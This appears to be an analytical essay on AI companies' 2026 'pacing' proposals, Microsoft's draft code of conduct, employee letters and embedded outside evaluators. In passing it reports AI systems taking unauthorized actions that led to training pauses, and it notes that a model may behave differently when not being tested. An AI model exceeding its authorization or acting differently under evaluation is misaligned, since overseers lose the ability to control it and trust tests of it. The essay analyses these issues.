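| Amodei, Anthropic | Evaluators; common limits on speed; keeping advanced chips from China; measures against unauthorised distillation | Common limits would hold back rivals too, and rules on distillation would protect Anthropic's models. Admitting evaluators alone is a cost |
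| Altman, OpenAI | Pacing; evaluators | OpenAI gains if rivals also slow down while it repairs its safeguards |
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | An industry standards body | Google would probably help to write the standards |
| Musk, xAI | Holding back releases while research continues | A company that is behind could keep catching up |
| Nadella, Microsoft | Wider use of AI; open models; independence from any one provider | Microsoft sells cloud computing and a choice of models |
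| Zuckerberg, Meta | No industry-wide slowdown; each company delays its own models | Meta could keep catching up |

A request that suits a company can still be sincere. Nadella may run a business that spreads AI because he thinks spreading it is good for people. An executive gives better evidence of conviction by asking for something that would hurt his own company more than its rivals. Only the offer of evaluators comes close to that, and Altman matched Amodei's promise almost at once, which removed much of the disadvantage.

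Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes reactions to the essay from people who took it for marketing ahead of the listing to people who thought it asked for far too little. In June, when Anthropic proposed a global mechanism for slowing down, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa had told Scientific American that he didn't think the call was genuine (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). The promise of evaluators partly addresses his doubt, because outsiders can see whether the company keeps it.

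### Nadella's post clause by clause

Nadella began his post of 13 September by saying that AI is "not worth pursuing" unless it helps humanity and stays "under human control". Hindustan Times' *‘Can’t be controlled by a handful’* quotes the post nearly in full.

Taken literally, Nadella's principle is demanding. In 2025, even Suleyman, his head of AI, knew of no reassuring way to control a system that keeps getting smarter. If nobody has found one since, the principle rules out building such a system now. But Nadella doesn't specify who decides whether AI meets his conditions. He also applies them to "the AI we build", so a company could build a system first and judge it later. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* would require agreement beforehand.

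Nadella also wants to "accelerate and spread the benefits of AI" across countries, communities and companies. This is compatible with pacing, since a company can develop new models more slowly while more people use the existing ones. A rural hospital, for example, could start using last year's diagnostic software during a pause in training new models. Microsoft also has a commercial interest in wider use, because it earns money when customers run AI on its cloud service, whoever made the model.

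Nadella claims that spreading the benefits of AI requires both closed and open-source models to thrive. He also wants AI to stay under human control, but a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Releasing a model might help more people, while holding it back might keep it under control, and Nadella gives no rule for choosing between them. Other companies had already disagreed about this. Willison notes that Anthropic did not sign a July letter supporting open models, and that Amodei responded to the letter with warnings about cyberattacks and biological attacks, while denying that Anthropic had ever wanted a ban.

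Halfway through the post, Nadella shifts from people controlling AI to firms keeping "full control" over their own knowledge. He asks that firms build that knowledge into models they own and avoid depending on one provider. Customers have good reasons to want this. Microsoft has a reason too, because a customer who isn't tied to OpenAI or Anthropic is more likely to buy from a company that offers many models. But this doesn't help people control AI, since a firm that fully owns its model can still lose control of it or use it to harm others.

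Nadella welcomes "deliberate pacing" and embedded evaluators only after making these requests. Altman had promised to admit evaluators to his company, but Nadella only welcomes the idea. He also objects to a "handful of entities" controlling superintelligence. This is a serious objection to Amodei's second step, because an agreement between a few leading laboratories could set the pace for everyone and shut out competitors. The same objection would also justify giving Microsoft a seat in the negotiations.

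### Microsoft's code of conduct

The next day Microsoft published a 37-page draft "Humanist AI Code of Conduct" (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The code takes priority over the instructions of the business running a model, and those take priority over the user's (Help Net Security, 2026, *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models*). For example, Microsoft's models must not help with weapons of mass destruction or mass surveillance, even if the business or the user tells them to. The models must also stay within their authorised tasks and accept attempts to interrupt, correct or shut them down. A model should fail at a task rather than break a rule, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*.

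These rules make "under human control" much more exact, so it can be tested. An evaluator could tell a model to stop halfway through a task and see whether it does, though the model might behave differently when it isn't being tested.

Microsoft has made less progress with "helping humanity". ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* quotes the company asking the public how to be "more concrete about the meaning of 'human flourishing'" and where its language is too vague to evaluate. Microsoft deserves credit for asking, but it also asked how to "continue to accelerate progress" within safety limits, a day after Nadella welcomed pacing.

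The code sets rules for how Microsoft's own models behave, but not for how fast the company develops them. Microsoft gave the public six weeks to comment on the draft and planned to apply a revised version from 2027. It hadn't trained any existing model on the draft, so nobody could tell by December whether the code had changed a product.

### Whether the promise made it easier to admit danger

An executive who warns that his product might kill people would normally seem disloyal to his company, but if the company exists to benefit humanity, he can present the warning as part of his job. That may have helped competitors discuss the danger openly. One OpenAI employee who signed the July letter said they were still "on the side of eliminating death and disease", to reassure accelerationist followers. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) records that in September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub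 Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

The timing is a reason not to give the promise much credit. OpenAI has promised to benefit humanity since 2015, yet Altman was still defending speed in July 2025. The promise stayed much the same, so it can't explain why he spoke differently a year later. Faster progress and the attack on Hugging Face can explain it, and Amodei gives them as the reasons for his own change of mind. Industry leaders had also acknowledged the risk of extinction in 2023, before either happened.

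The word "pacing" probably did more than the word "benefit" to bring competitors together. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) calls it a "more anodyne term" and notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Musk, who expected research to continue, and Amodei, who asked for limits on progress, could both endorse pacing.

Employees used their companies' statements as a standard. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, explaining why he signed the July letter, cited his employer's position that democratic processes, not individual laboratories, should decide the pace of AI. He then asked for more openness about training and about how companies use their models internally, since the public can't decide without that information. This specific statement about who should decide supported his request much better than the general promise to benefit humanity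 would have, because his managers could have replied that moving fast was beneficial.

### Recruitment and dissent

No published survey seems to have asked laboratory staff whether a mission statement affected their decision to join, stay or leave. The best available account of recruitment comes from an interested party, Amodei (2026). In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he writes that many of Anthropic's recruits chose it because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and claims that those companies then nearly always become more interested in the practice.

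Amodei describes a plausible way for good conduct to spread, but he gives no figures. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi worries that candidates might praise a practice because they want the job and think it will help them fit in. Amodei is also describing practices rather than the promise to benefit humanity. The leading laboratories all make that promise, so a candidate can't use it to choose between them.

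Support for the July letter varied between companies. thezvi quotes a count from the evening of 28 July, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatories | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Anthropic's share may be higher because its reputation attracts people who worry about AI. But its chief executive had signed the letter, which may have encouraged his staff to do the same. The staff numbers are also rough and presumably include many people who don't work on AI models.

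Disagreeing with an employer is harder than signing a letter it supports. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from warning the public. The Hill reports that six of them stayed anonymous. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the 2026 list of signatories, shows 267 of the 1,134 as anonymous, just under a quarter. Talking about risk may have become safer since 2024, but the two groups are hard to compare because the earlier one was criticising its employers and the later one was asking the government for help.

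A more discouraging case came in early 2026, when staff at rival companies jointly urged limits on military AI while the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its own limits, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. OpenAI signed its deal with the Pentagon anyway. Neither of the 2026 letters included a threat to leave, unlike the 2023 letter that helped bring Altman back.

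### Who checks and who slows down

By December the companies had made the most progress on outside checking. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company computers and about the same access as its own risk assessors. Under the terms described in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can redact narrowly defined kinds of information, but METR can object publicly. METR can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

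Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks, needs the company's approval first. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, Anthropic and OpenAI at first sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. The companies still choose their own evaluators.

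Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says the comparison works against Anthropic, because banks get whole teams of examiners and six people can't audit a frontier laboratory. Bank examiners also work for a public authority that can penalise the bank, whereas METR's main power is to publish its findings. In December, thezvi thought the laboratories were doing good things by letting evaluators in, but that the promise of employee-like access had "not entirely survived contact with reality".

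AI companies had agreed on little about who should slow down and by how much. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training and OpenAI shelved a model after their own systems misbehaved, not under any agreement on pace. In his November essay, Amodei was still proposing common limits as principles for future legislation, including "speed limits" to prevent AI from taking over its own improvement entirely.

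Amodei's third step, agreement between governments, had hardly begun. Trump had rejected a slowdown within a day of the September essay. Alberto quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* describing the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. It was easy to read that way because Amodei had combined an appeal on behalf of humanity with a request to keep advanced chips from China. The American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which might help them respond to an accident but doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

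Amodei also wrote in November that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". thezvi found no explanation of why Amodei believes this or how Anthropic would discover in time that it was wrong. Hubinger had admitted two months earlier that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Amodei could answer that Anthropic hasn't built one, and that pacing is meant to provide time to find a plan.
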